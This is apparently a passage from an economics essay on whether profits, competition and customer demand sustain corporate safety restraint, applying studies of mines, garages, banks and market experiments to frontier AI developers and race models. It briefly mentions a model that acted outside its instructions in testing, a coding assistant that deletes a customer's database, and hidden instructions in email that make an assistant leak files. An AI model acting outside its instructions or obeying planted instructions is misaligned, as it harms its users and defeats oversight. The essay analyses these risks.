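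Suppose a mine that produces $100,000 of metal a day must stop work for a day to repair its roof supports. The repair costs it $100,000 in delayed or lost sales. If the metal price doubles, the mine can afford the repair more easily, but it gives up $200,000 by stopping. For the mines as a whole, the larger loss from stopping outweighed the greater ability to pay. Higher profits therefore make restraint easier only if restraint does not also become more expensive.

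### Garages and rating agencies

The studies of rivalry start from a different concern, that customers may leave a company because it behaves well. In New York State, private garages test vehicles for excessive emissions. Drivers must repair cars that fail, so most want a pass even if their car's emissions are too high. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages.

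*Customer-Driven Misconduct* found that garages with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed. This is an association, and garages do not choose their locations at random, so local differences in cars or drivers might explain part of it. The paper also argues that the problem is worse when garages have little freedom to compete on price, because they can still compete by offering easier tests.

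Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, but the borrower usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, took a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less reliable predictors of which borrowers would default and what interest rates investors demanded.

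An earlier draft, Becker and Milbourn's *Reputation and competition* (2009), explains how protection from competition may have helped keep ratings honest. An agency that expects large profits for years has reason to protect its reputation, but less reason once rivals reduce those profits. The study's main weakness is that it follows one new competitor in one industry, so other changes in the bond market during the same years could have affected the results.

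More rivals need not produce this outcome. A theoretical paper, *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes a strong emotional reaction.

### Banks and Chinese manufacturers

Michael Keeley applied the argument about future profits to banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). American states had long restricted where banks could open branches, which protected local banks from competition. This made a bank licence valuable, and owners would lose it if their bank failed. As the restrictions loosened, licences lost value and owners had less reason to be careful. Deposit insurance made this worse, because insured depositors had little reason to move their money out of a risky bank.

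Keeley studied large US banking groups in the 1970s and 1980s. Groups whose share prices suggested more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. But share prices are an indirect measure of market power because they also reflect good management.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged the theory in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that a bank with few rivals can charge borrowers more. A business that pays high interest has less to gain from a safe project, so it may choose a riskier one. More borrowers then default, and the bank becomes more likely to fail. Boyd and De Nicoló did not measure this effect, but their model shows that a bank with few rivals may become riskier through its borrowers' choices even if the bank itself is cautious.

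Duanmu, Bu and Pittman concluded in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance? Evidence from China* (2018) that stronger competition worsened the environmental performance of Chinese manufacturers. The result fits the theory, but competition also lowers profits, so the result alone does not show whether the companies polluted more because they were poorer or because they feared losing customers.

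Competition can also improve conduct. In *The Division of Spoils* (2001), Sandra Black and Philip Strahan used survey data on bank employees' pay to study the loosening of the same kind of branching restrictions. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by only 3%, so the pay gap narrowed without women becoming better paid. Banks had apparently been sharing their extra profits mainly with men, and competition left less to share. Women also gained a larger share of managerial jobs.

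Keeley concluded that competition made banks more reckless, while Black and Strahan concluded that it made them discriminate less against women. Both results fit Becker's and Shleifer's reasoning, because favouring men cost the banks money, whereas taking risks at the deposit insurer's expense could make them money.

### Why money and rivalry are different tests

Neither a company's profits nor its number of rivals is enough to show how much restraint it could sustain financially. An efficient company can be rich despite having many rivals, and a company with few rivals can still be poor if it has borrowed too much.

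The tax holiday, the credit crisis and the dot-com boom changed how much money companies had while leaving most of their rivals in place, so they are good tests of what slack does in a given market. They cannot show that competition caused a company's lack of slack in the first place, though that is plausible.

A new rival has a separate effect, because it gives customers somewhere else to go. A driver whose car fails its test can switch garages, whether the first garage is rich or poor. A rich garage can survive losing the customer, but it still has a commercial reason to pass the next car. Having more money lets a company resist this pressure for longer, but the amount of pressure depends on rivalry.

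The United States stopped controlling airlines' routes and fares in 1978, and new competitors entered the market. Rose found no increase in accident risk after deregulation, even though less profitable airlines in her sample had more accidents. Deregulation may not have lowered profits enough to affect safety, or federal safety rules, which remained in force, may have limited any harm to safety. Improving technology could also have hidden a small increase in risk.

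The studies of company finances give good support to the claim that companies with less to spend tend to show less restraint. They barely test the stronger claim about companies without rents, because most of the companies studied were large and established, and even those short of finance were seldom close to having nothing to spare. The evidence on rivalry is thinner, and whether rivalry appears to improve or worsen behavior depends on what customers want and whether misconduct saves money.

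### Harm that buyers do not punish

The studies cover very different industries, but the people who buy the product seldom punish the harm.

| Study | Harm | Who suffers most | Why buyers do little about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose | Aircraft accidents | Passengers and crew | They cannot judge an airline's maintenance |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Workplace injuries | Employees | They rarely know how safe the workplace is |
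| Xu and Kim | Toxic releases | People living nearby | The product works just as well |
| Bennett and colleagues | Vehicle exhaust | Everyone who breathes the air | Drivers benefit from an easy test |
| Becker and Milbourn | Inflated credit ratings | Investors | The borrower who pays wants a high rating |
| Keeley | Bank failures | The deposit insurer | Insured depositors are protected |

Air travel comes closest to an exception, because passengers care a great deal about crashes. But Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, which he attributes to market failures. Passengers may want a safer airline but be unable to tell which one is safer.

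Frontier AI shares this feature. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code more easily than they can tell how thoroughly the company tested it, and much of the possible harm would fall on people other than the customers. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to small decisions about AI safety, such as whether to hire more testers or fix a known fault.

### Rare catastrophes

The findings are harder to apply to catastrophes, because researchers need many events to detect a pattern. Even the airlines in Rose's study averaged only one fatal accident every six years, so she relied mainly on a count that included non-fatal accidents. She assumed that both kinds had the same underlying causes. AI has no record of catastrophes to count, and its minor failures may have different causes from major ones.

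The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, also shows that a profitable firm can still underspend on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world at the time and could easily have paid for the valve, but the managers of a single plant may have to meet a tight budget even when the parent company is rich.

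The prospect of future profits also offers only limited protection against extreme harm. The owners of a valuable business have good reason to avoid an accident that would destroy it, but they can lose no more than the business is worth. If a $50 billion disaster would bankrupt the company, they have no greater financial interest in preventing a $5 trillion one.

Finally, the studies mostly measure gradual changes, such as 8% fewer injuries or 14% less pollution, which companies can make by spending somewhat more on equipment, training or repairs. Preventing a catastrophe might require a company to withhold its main product for months while rivals keep selling theirs. Spending a little more on safety in good years doesn't show that a company would accept a loss of that size. The results for metal mines suggest that companies might be least willing to stop when demand is strongest.

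## Can customers' demand for safety make restraint pay?

In most of the earlier studies, the harm fell on people other than the customers, so customers had little reason to punish the companies responsible. But some customers care about harm, and a company that wins their business may earn back what it spends on prevention. A company that spends only what its customers will pay for is not, strictly, showing restraint, because it gives up no profit. Still, the more safety customers pay for, the less a company has to fund from its own rents or savings.

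### Why an honest seller needs a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that buyers can check only after they have paid. They assumed that no court would enforce the promise and that managers did not value honesty for its own sake. In their model, if a seller cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and never trust the seller again. Even this punishment does not keep sellers honest in a perfectly competitive market, because an honest seller there earns nothing above its costs and so has no future profit to lose.

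Let *H* be the yearly profit from honest selling, *C* the profit from one year of cheating and *r* the interest rate. If each year's profit arrives at the end of the year, honest selling is worth *H*/*r* today and cheating is worth *C*/(1 + *r*). The seller therefore stays honest only if

*C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 10%, cheating pays if it brings in more than eleven times an honest year's profit.

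Suppose a good water filter costs $10 to make and a poor one, which looks the same, costs $7. At the competitive price of $10, an honest maker earns nothing, while a cheat earns $3 on each filter, worth $2.73 today. At $10.50, an honest maker earns 50 cents on each filter, year after year. For each filter sold per year, that income is worth $5 today, compared with $3.18 from cheating. The two are equal at $10.30, so buyers must pay a premium of at least 30 cents to get a good filter. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

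The premium a company needs depends on its circumstances. A company so short of cash that it discounts the future at 50% a year needs $1.50 instead of 30 cents, which fits the evidence that tight finances lead to worse conduct. If the company expects its sales to grow by 5% a year, 14 cents is enough, because it has more future business to lose. If buyers take five years to notice that the filters are poor, the premium rises to $1.83. If everyone knows when the company will close, no premium is enough. The company will cheat in its final year, so buyers will not pay extra then. It therefore has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

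Rivals cannot compete the premium away by cutting prices, because informed buyers know that a maker charging less than $10.30 will cheat. Instead, companies compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive shopfront. A maker that sells 1,000 filters a year collects $300 in premiums and might spend $3,000 building its reputation, which makes the $300 a normal 10% return on that investment. A trusted company can therefore charge well above its running costs and still earn no economic rent.

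The company also cannot spend the premium on something else and remain trustworthy. Suppose the filter maker spends 20 cents of its 30-cent premium on reducing smoke from its factory, a change its customers do not value. It now earns only 10 cents on each filter it sells honestly, so cheating becomes more profitable again. The company must charge at least $10.50 to pay for the cleaner factory and keep its promise to customers credible.

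### When buyers care about other people

Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, considered customers who want to protect others. In their model, a company can bundle its product with a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. For example, a shoemaker might refuse to use child labour. Some companies sell the plain product at cost to buyers who do not care, while others add the public good and raise the price for caring buyers by exactly what it costs. Neither kind of company earns any rent. Customers therefore supply the money for good works in this model, which is a reply to Baumol's argument that intense competition leaves companies no money for them.

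Each buyer will pay only for their own share of a safety measure's benefit. Suppose a measure costs $1 and is worth 5 cents to each of 100 caring buyers, whoever pays for it. Together they would gain $5, but no single buyer would pay $1 to gain 5 cents. If *f*(*G*) is the value each caring buyer places on an amount *G* of this public good, and each unit costs *α*, the market stops supplying it when *f*′(*G*) = *α*. The *n* caring buyers would benefit from more of it until *n* × *f*′(*G*) = *α*. Besley and Ghatak cite British figures from 2005 in which 83% of consumers intended to shop ethically on a regular basis but only about 5% did so consistently.

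A stricter standard for all the ethical companies could make every caring buyer better off. But the standard would not survive competition, because one company could attract those buyers by offering a slightly smaller contribution at a lower price.

Customers also have to believe that the company is keeping its promise. Besley and Ghatak extend Klein and Leffler's reasoning to buyers who detect cheating only some of the time. If buyers catch a cheating company with probability *q* in any year, the premium must be at least *r*/*q* times what the company saves by breaking its promise. The table applies this to a promise that costs $3 to keep on a product that costs $10 in total, with an interest rate *r* of 10%.

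| Chance of catching a cheat each year | Smallest premium | Lowest credible price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $0.30 | $10.30 |
| 50% | $0.60 | $10.60 |
| 10% | $3.00 | $13.00 |
| 1% | $30.00 | $40.00 |

Few customers would pay $40 for a product that costs $10 to make, so a promise that buyers can rarely check will usually fail. Outside inspection can lower that premium. A company might let a campaign group examine its factories, or pay the Fairtrade Foundation to certify its coffee.

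### Evidence that competition improves conduct

Some studies find the opposite of what the rent argument implies. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, found that companies in more competitive industries had better social ratings and polluted less. Ratings also improved when imports took a larger share of the market. Companies in the same industry differed more from one another where competition was stronger, as would be expected if only some of them served customers who cared about social performance.

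These patterns do not prove that competition caused the better conduct. In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Flammer (2015) points out that chief executives who think long-term may both invest in good works and choose industries with less competition. Companies might also use good works to keep rivals out.

To get around this problem, Flammer studied 34 large cuts in US import tariffs during the 1990s, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average and exposed manufacturers to more foreign competition. She compared 254 affected companies with 254 similar ones whose industries had no such cut, using a rating that counts good practices towards employees, customers, the environment and society. The affected companies had averaged 1.75 good practices before the cuts. Over the next three years they gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the others, or about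 18% to 23% of that earlier average.

About five-sixths of the gain came from better practices towards employees and customers, who can reward a company directly. The environmental gain was small, and the gain for society at large was close to zero. The rating also leaves out bad practices, so a company could have earned a point for childcare while polluting more. The results are good evidence that competition can improve how a company treats people it depends on, but much weaker evidence that it protects people the company doesn't depend on.

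The companies in Flammer's sample were also fairly profitable before the tariff cuts, with profits of about 7% of their assets. They could afford to invest in better relations with staff and customers, so their response is weak evidence about companies with no rents.

*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, a working paper covering 48 countries from 2002 to 2015, also concludes that stronger competition leads companies to do more on social responsibility. The effect was larger in countries where people expect businesses to treat others fairly and protect the environment.

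### Cleaner cars

In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition does more to encourage clean innovation when buyers care about the environment. They counted patents held by 7,060 companies in the car industry, classing those for electric and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for petrol and diesel engines as dirty. They compared 1998–2002 with 2008–2012 and used surveys from 25 countries to estimate how willing each company's likely customers were to pay for a better environment.

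Aghion and colleagues found that clean patents grew about 16% faster than dirty ones when customers' environmental concern was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies. The gap was 20% where competition was also one standard deviation above average. Competition by itself had no clear effect once they allowed for differences between industries and countries.

Their theory explains why the two work together. If rival carmakers sell equally clean cars, competition drives their profits down. A company that invents a cleaner car can charge concerned buyers more until its rivals copy it. The fiercer the competition among similar cars, the more a company gains by escaping it.

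Demand from concerned buyers had limits, however. The clean share of patents rose by 35 percentage points between the two periods. Aghion and colleagues attribute about 20 of those points to higher fuel prices, which made clean cars attractive even to drivers unconcerned about pollution. Changes in environmental concern and competition slightly reduced the share, partly because concern fell in most of the countries. Patents measure research rather than pollution, and because competition lowers car prices, people may buy more cars and pollute more even as the technology improves.

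Whether competition improves conduct therefore seems to depend on both what customers want and what they can see. A car buyer who cares about pollution can see that a car runs on a battery, but airline passengers cannot inspect maintenance. New York's drivers could tell which garages were lenient, but they wanted leniency.

### What business buyers of AI pay for

A business that uses an AI model has reason to pay for reliability, since it bears much of the loss when the model fails. It also needs to protect its confidential data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train their models on business customers' data by default, and any of them would probably lose customers if it withdrew the promise while the others kept it.

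| Protection | Who benefits most | What a buyer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable answers and code | The buyer | Results on its own work |
| Data protection | The buyer and its clients | Contracts and security audits |
| Resistance to hidden instructions from outsiders | The buyer | Simulated attacks |
| Refusal to help a user build a weapon | Strangers | Some refusals, but rarely the full risk |
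| A delayed release after worrying tests | Mostly strangers | Usually only what the developer discloses |

Resistance to misuse therefore covers two different protections. If an outsider hides instructions in an email that make a company's AI assistant leak the company's files, the company is the victim and will pay to prevent it. If the user wants to do harm, the safeguard protects other people and makes the product less useful to that user. Some lawful buyers also want fewer limits, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use showed. Stronger competition for such buyers could weaken safeguards, just as competition made vehicle tests easier to pass.

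Selling to businesses gives a company a stronger incentive to protect its reputation. Anthropic's largest customers can test a model far more thoroughly than a household can, and many customers can reduce their spending at any time. A drop in reliability would therefore quickly reduce the company's revenue, and Klein and Leffler's model implies that a small price premium would be enough to deter it from lowering quality. But businesses are less likely than consumers to pay extra for the sake of strangers. Flammer found that tariff cuts improved social ratings more at companies that sold to the public, although she warns that other differences between these companies and the rest could explain the result.

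Customers' interests overlap with everyone else's when the same fault endangers both. A coding assistant that ignores its instructions might delete a customer's database today, and a more capable model with the same fault might attack someone else's computers. Research that makes models follow instructions could prevent both. Customers would pay for this research until their own losses were small, but the danger to everyone else could still be large.

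### The "race to the top"

Anthropic says it wants to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to be the safest. The idea is that safety helps a company win business and that rivals will then copy its safety practices. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. It had no commercial use at first, but it attracted researchers to Anthropic, and other companies took it up. He accepted that this reduced Anthropic's advantage and said the company would then have to find something new.

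Amodei's example concerns recruits rather than customers. This fits Flammer's finding that the largest gains went to employees, but it doesn't show that buyers will pay for safety. If rivals copied a costly protection in full, Anthropic would lose the extra business that had helped pay for it. All the companies would then bear the cost, which would make it easier for each to afford. But if customers didn't value the protection, any company could drop it and undercut the others.

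Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Competition for customers may have played little part in this, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy also costs a company much less money than delaying a model.

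Sales figures are weak evidence that safety attracts customers. A company may choose Claude because it writes good code, because it protects data or because Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities, and the revenue looks the same in each case. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that businesses chose models mainly for their performance. The firm benefits if Anthropic looks popular, so its survey deserves somewhat less weight, and "performance" could include reliability. But even a survey by an Anthropic investor gives no sign that businesses will pay to protect the public. A better test would offer buyers two equally capable and reliable models, one of them more expensive because its developer had spent longer testing for dangers to the public.

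Critics reply that Anthropic can lead by example only if its models are about as capable as its rivals', and that building such models puts more pressure on everyone to move quickly. They also doubt that customers who want reliable products will demand protection from the rarest and worst dangers. Anthropic could answer that a company with no customers would have little influence over what others do. Both sides could be right, since competition might make models more reliable for users but do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

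The three-month delay may be in the interests of the company's customers, because its new model acted outside its instructions in testing and few businesses want software that does this. However, customers will know about the fault only if the company tells them. If the rival has tested its own model less carefully, it may have found no fault to report, and customers who hear the company's warning could switch to the more dangerous product.

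## Does restraint achieve anything if a rival takes the business?

When customers leave a cautious company, a rival may supply what that company declined to sell. This is called replacement, and it is the basis for the familiar argument that "if we don't do it, someone else will." Dewatripont and Tirole cite arms exporters, banks that sell toxic products and farmers who keep animals in cages as users of this argument, and AI companies use it too. The farmers say that without cages, their country would import cheaper meat from less humane farms. The argument is a claim about consequences that may be true in one market and false in another. It can change how people behave even where it is false.

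### How much harm restraint averts

If a company withholds one unit of its product, that unit does no harm. But a rival may make the sale instead and cause harm of its own. For each unit withheld,

harm averted = own harm − replacement share × rival's harm.

The replacement share is the fraction of the withheld sales that rivals make. Suppose those sales would do 10 units of harm if the company made them all and 12 if rivals did. If rivals replace half the sales, they do 6 units of harm, so restraint averts 4. If they replace nine tenths, they do 10.8 units, so restraint adds 0.8. Restraint reduces total harm only if the replacement share is below 10/12, or about 83%.

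| Share of sales replaced | Rival's harm is 8 | Rival's harm is 10 | Rival's harm is 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 2.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| All | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Restraint can add harm only if the rival's product is more dangerous than the company's own. Even then, the share of the company's lost sales that the rival picks up must exceed the company's own harm divided by the rival's. If the company's product does 10 units of harm and the rival's does 12, that share must be more than five sixths. If the rival's does 30, just over one third is enough.

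Dewatripont and Tirole use a more general version of this calculation. They compare a supplier's conduct with each alternative its customers might turn to, weighted by the share of customers who would choose it. One alternative is to buy from nobody in the industry, which may also do harm. For example, people who give up natural gas may use less energy or go back to coal.

The replacement share tends to rise with the number of rivals. In the earlier example of two firms with identical products, the restrained firm cut its output by 2 units and its rival added 1, so the rival replaced half. With *n* firms, the same model gives a replacement share of (*n* − 1)/*n*. If a unit causes harm of 10 when the restrained firm makes it and 12 when a rival does, each unit the firm cuts lowers total harm by 4 with two firms, leaves it unchanged with six, and raises it by 0.8 with ten. That many firms could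 survive only if fixed costs were lower than in the example. More competition can therefore make restraint less effective as well as less affordable.

Companies seldom know precisely how much harm their own products or their rivals' products do, and they have an interest in thinking that their rivals' are worse. Two companies might each estimate that their own product does 10 units of harm and the other's does 12. If the rival would take nine tenths of any business given up, each company will conclude that holding back would increase the total harm, and they cannot both be right. If both products actually do 11 units of harm, restraint by either company would prevent a net 1.1 units.

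### When the rival arrives later

Restraint can reduce harm even if a rival eventually takes all the business, as long as the rival takes time to do so. Suppose a product would do 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, until something newer supersedes it, for a total of 240. If the company withholds it and an equally harmful rival product takes all the business four months later, the total falls to 200. If the rival's product does 12 units a month instead, the total is still 240, so withholding the product doesn't reduce harm.

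The result changes if people use the delay to prepare. Suppose researchers need four months to develop a defence that cuts the harm from either product by a quarter. If the company releases its product immediately, it causes 10 units of harm a month for four months and 7.5 a month for the other twenty, a total of 190. If the company holds back, the defence is ready when the rival arrives, and the rival's product causes 9 units a month for twenty months, a total of 180. Holding back therefore averts 10 units of harm, even though the rival's more harmful product takes every sale.

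This works only if the researchers can prepare before the product is on sale. For example, a developer could show software companies which flaws its model can find, so the companies can fix them before attackers have a similar tool. Preparation matters most when the danger is a single disaster. If releasing a model carries a 2% chance of disaster no matter when it is released, waiting only postpones the risk unless someone uses the time to reduce it. A company that uses the time to fix its own model also doesn't make a rival's safer unless it shares what it has learned.

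In the case of the doubtful model, the rival is weeks away from releasing one of similar ability, so three months of testing would keep such a model off the market for only a few weeks.

Restraint by the leader can also delay the companies behind it. Followers can train models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, and can learn from the leader that an approach works and is worth funding. Suppose a follower would need 14 months on its own but can match the leader's model six months after its release. If the leader releases now, the follower catches up in month 6, and a three-month wait moves that to month 9. A ten-month wait would delay the follower by only eight months, because it would finish its own work in month 14.

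This effect depends on the leader being clearly ahead. If two companies are level and only one holds back, followers can learn from the model the other releases. The effect also depends on what the leader withholds, since a company that delays its product but publishes its methods still helps others catch up.

### Owners who care about consequences

Dewatripont and Tirole showed in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024 that competition need not lower the standards of an owner who cares only about results. This holds even though such an owner might seem especially likely to accept the replacement argument, since they see no value in a sacrifice that changes nothing.

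As in the earlier example of the misleading claim, a company can cut its price until no customer wants to leave, and then the rival has no sales to replace. The owner then only has to decide whether better conduct is worth its cost. Let *a* be the company's standard of conduct, *W*(*a*) the good it does per unit sold and *α* the value the owner places on that good, in dollars of profit. Let *c*(*a*) be the unit cost and *φ*(*a*) the discount customers require, which is negative if they like the higher standard. The owner raises the standard until

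*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The left side is the value to the owner of a slightly higher standard, and the right side is the added cost of production and discounts. Neither side depends on the number of rivals or on how readily customers switch. A monopolist and a company with twenty rivals would choose the same standard if their owners, costs and customers were alike.

The proof assumes that owners care about harm in proportion to sales, but some may think deception equally wrong whether it affects ten people or ten thousand. Honesty costs such an owner less profit, and so becomes easier, if new rivals take some of the company's customers, but it costs more if competition leaves fewer, larger companies. Owners who follow Kant's rule of acting as they would want everyone to act will ignore whether a rival would take the business, however many rivals they have.

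The proof also assumes that prices can move, and fixing them changes the result. Suppose a regulator sets a price of $20 for a service that costs $12 to provide, and all 100 customers prefer whichever of two companies has the lower standard. If both companies keep a high standard, they split the customers and earn $400 each. If only one lowers its standard, it takes all 100 customers and earns another $400. Its owner will refuse to do so if he values the extra harm at $5 a customer, or $500 in total. But if the rival has already lowered its standard, keeping the high one costs him $400 and protects nobody. Two such owners could therefore both keep the high standard or both lower it, depending on what each expects the other to do.

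Pausing a model's release is more like this case than the one in which prices can move. A company cannot keep its customers by discounting a product it isn't selling. It could discount its older model, but perhaps not by enough if the rival's new one is much better. Dewatripont and Tirole's result is more reassuring about gradual improvements, such as stricter safeguards on a model that remains on sale.

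### When ethical suppliers copy the rest

Dewatripont and Tirole reach a less comfortable conclusion about non-profits and unusually ethical companies, assuming that suppliers have the same costs and face the same demand, that every customer buys from someone, and that no supplier can sell below cost or rely on a patron to cover losses.

Suppose every clinic in a town is a non-profit that charges patients exactly what treatment costs. Many patients want antibiotics they do not need, and the clinics refuse. Then a for-profit clinic opens and prescribes them freely. The non-profits have no profit margin, so they cannot keep patients by cutting prices. If they hold to their standard, they lose patients to the new clinic, so they relax it a little to keep some of those patients from going to a clinic that prescribes even more freely. A single for-profit entrant is enough to lower every non-profit's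 standard, and the more interchangeable the clinics seem to patients, the closer those standards come to that of the least scrupulous for-profit.

A company with very ethical owners can end up in the same position even if it is allowed to make a profit. To win customers from worse rivals, it cuts its price until it has no margin left. In this model, suppliers lower their standards because they care about consequences. But the decline has a limit, because even the least scrupulous company will keep any standard that customers, workers or investors reward.

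Dewatripont and Tirole cite research on hospitals by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock (2005) as evidence. Non-profit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results, and donors gave them less. This fits the theory, but it shows a change in the hospitals' priorities rather than worse treatment of patients.

### Do markets change people's values?

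Dewatripont and Tirole assume that taking part in a market does not change what people value. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reported an experiment that seemed to show otherwise. Participants could earn money by letting the experimenters kill a mouse left over from animal research. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10. Another 72 people bargained over €20 in pairs of one buyer and one seller, and the mouse died if they agreed. Among the sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports 76% for larger markets with seven buyers and nine sellers. Buyers in these markets could turn to another seller if one refused, but this seems to have made little difference.

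Economists disagree about what the experiment means. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, call the claim of moral decline unfounded and argue that the results support the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone made one choice, while those in the market played ten rounds. They ran a similar experiment with students in Zurich, who could either take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many were willing to take 10 francs or less in at least one round.

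| | One round | Ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding alone | 41.2% of 102 | 69.4% of 98 |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% of 98 | 74.5% of 106 |

The market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Part of the increase over ten rounds comes from the counting method, which includes anyone who took the money even once. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57% both in the market and outside it, still higher than after a single round. They conclude that neither experiment supports the claim that markets erode moral values, but they do not say they have shown that markets never do.

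Bargaining over a mouse also differs from most trade because nobody can make the deal harmless. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which companies could make a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that did not. If everyone cared only about money, they would trade only the harmful one. An earlier draft of the paper reports that roughly 45% of the products traded were harmless, and buyers paid more for them. Stronger competition did not make participants care less about the third party. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the study lists one successful replication, in which it made only a slight difference whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread over many.

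### Forty-five experiments on one question

These studies may disagree partly because each tests a broad question with a single design. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and 18,123 people took part. In one experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, participants competed at a computer task and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

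On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of about −0.085 in Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the usual spread among individuals. Researchers typically call 0.2 a small effect. This one would move an average person to about the 47th percentile of people who were not competing. Of the 45 experiments, eight found at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two found that it made behaviour better, and 35 found no clear effect. The designs that other teams rated in the top half showed no clear effect overall.

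The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen experiment could plausibly yield a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31, so neither the mouse experiment nor the leprosy-patient experiment can settle the question. Huber and colleagues' experiments involved small sums and strangers on the internet, which limits what the results can show about executives with billions of dollars at stake.

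Losing may encourage dishonesty more than competition itself does. Medical Xpress (2023) describes one team's number-guessing game in which only the losers became more dishonest (an effect of −0.34). The team found this pattern while exploring its data, and nobody had yet repeated the result, so it is only a hint that companies might cut corners when they fall behind.

### The replacement excuse

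Few of these experiments isolate the belief that someone else would do the same thing anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole describe a 2020 experiment by Falk and others that comes closer. Some participants decided alone whether to give up €10 to save a mouse. Others were in groups of eight, and the mouse survived only if all eight gave up the money. People in the groups kept the money much more often. They may have been right that giving it up would achieve nothing, so the experiment cannot show whether they were calculating honestly or making an excuse.

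*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reports that people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but did not use this excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. If people were simply calculating consequences, a norm should make little difference.

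AI developers have no settled norm for how long to test a model that has acted outside its instructions. An executive who would never falsify a test result, whatever rivals did, might therefore still think it acceptable to cut this testing short because someone else will release a model anyway.

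## What do race models say about a company that is rich but can be overtaken?

If the first company to reach a new level of AI wins most of the future business, an executive tempted to cut testing short has a further reason to hurry, even when the company is rich.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and has $50 billion in cash. Being first with a new kind of model would be worth $1 trillion, and coming second would be worth nothing. If the company releases now, it has a 60% chance of being first, but a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys it. Three more months of testing would cut the risk of disaster to 3% and the chance of being first to 40%. The company can afford the $2.5 billion of profit it would lose by waiting, but its expected prize would fall from $570 billion (60% × 95% × $1 trillion) to $388 billion. Waiting would be the better choice only if the company's chance of being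 first stayed above about 59%.

The banks Michael Keeley studied were careful because they already held valuable licences and would lose them by failing. A company in a race does not hold the prize yet, so a larger prize can make it less careful.

### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple, widely cited model of such a race. Each team has a capability (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and a failed project causes a disaster.

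A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds another one winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company interested only in profit, enmity is the share of the prize it loses by coming second.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and that is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays only if

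*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

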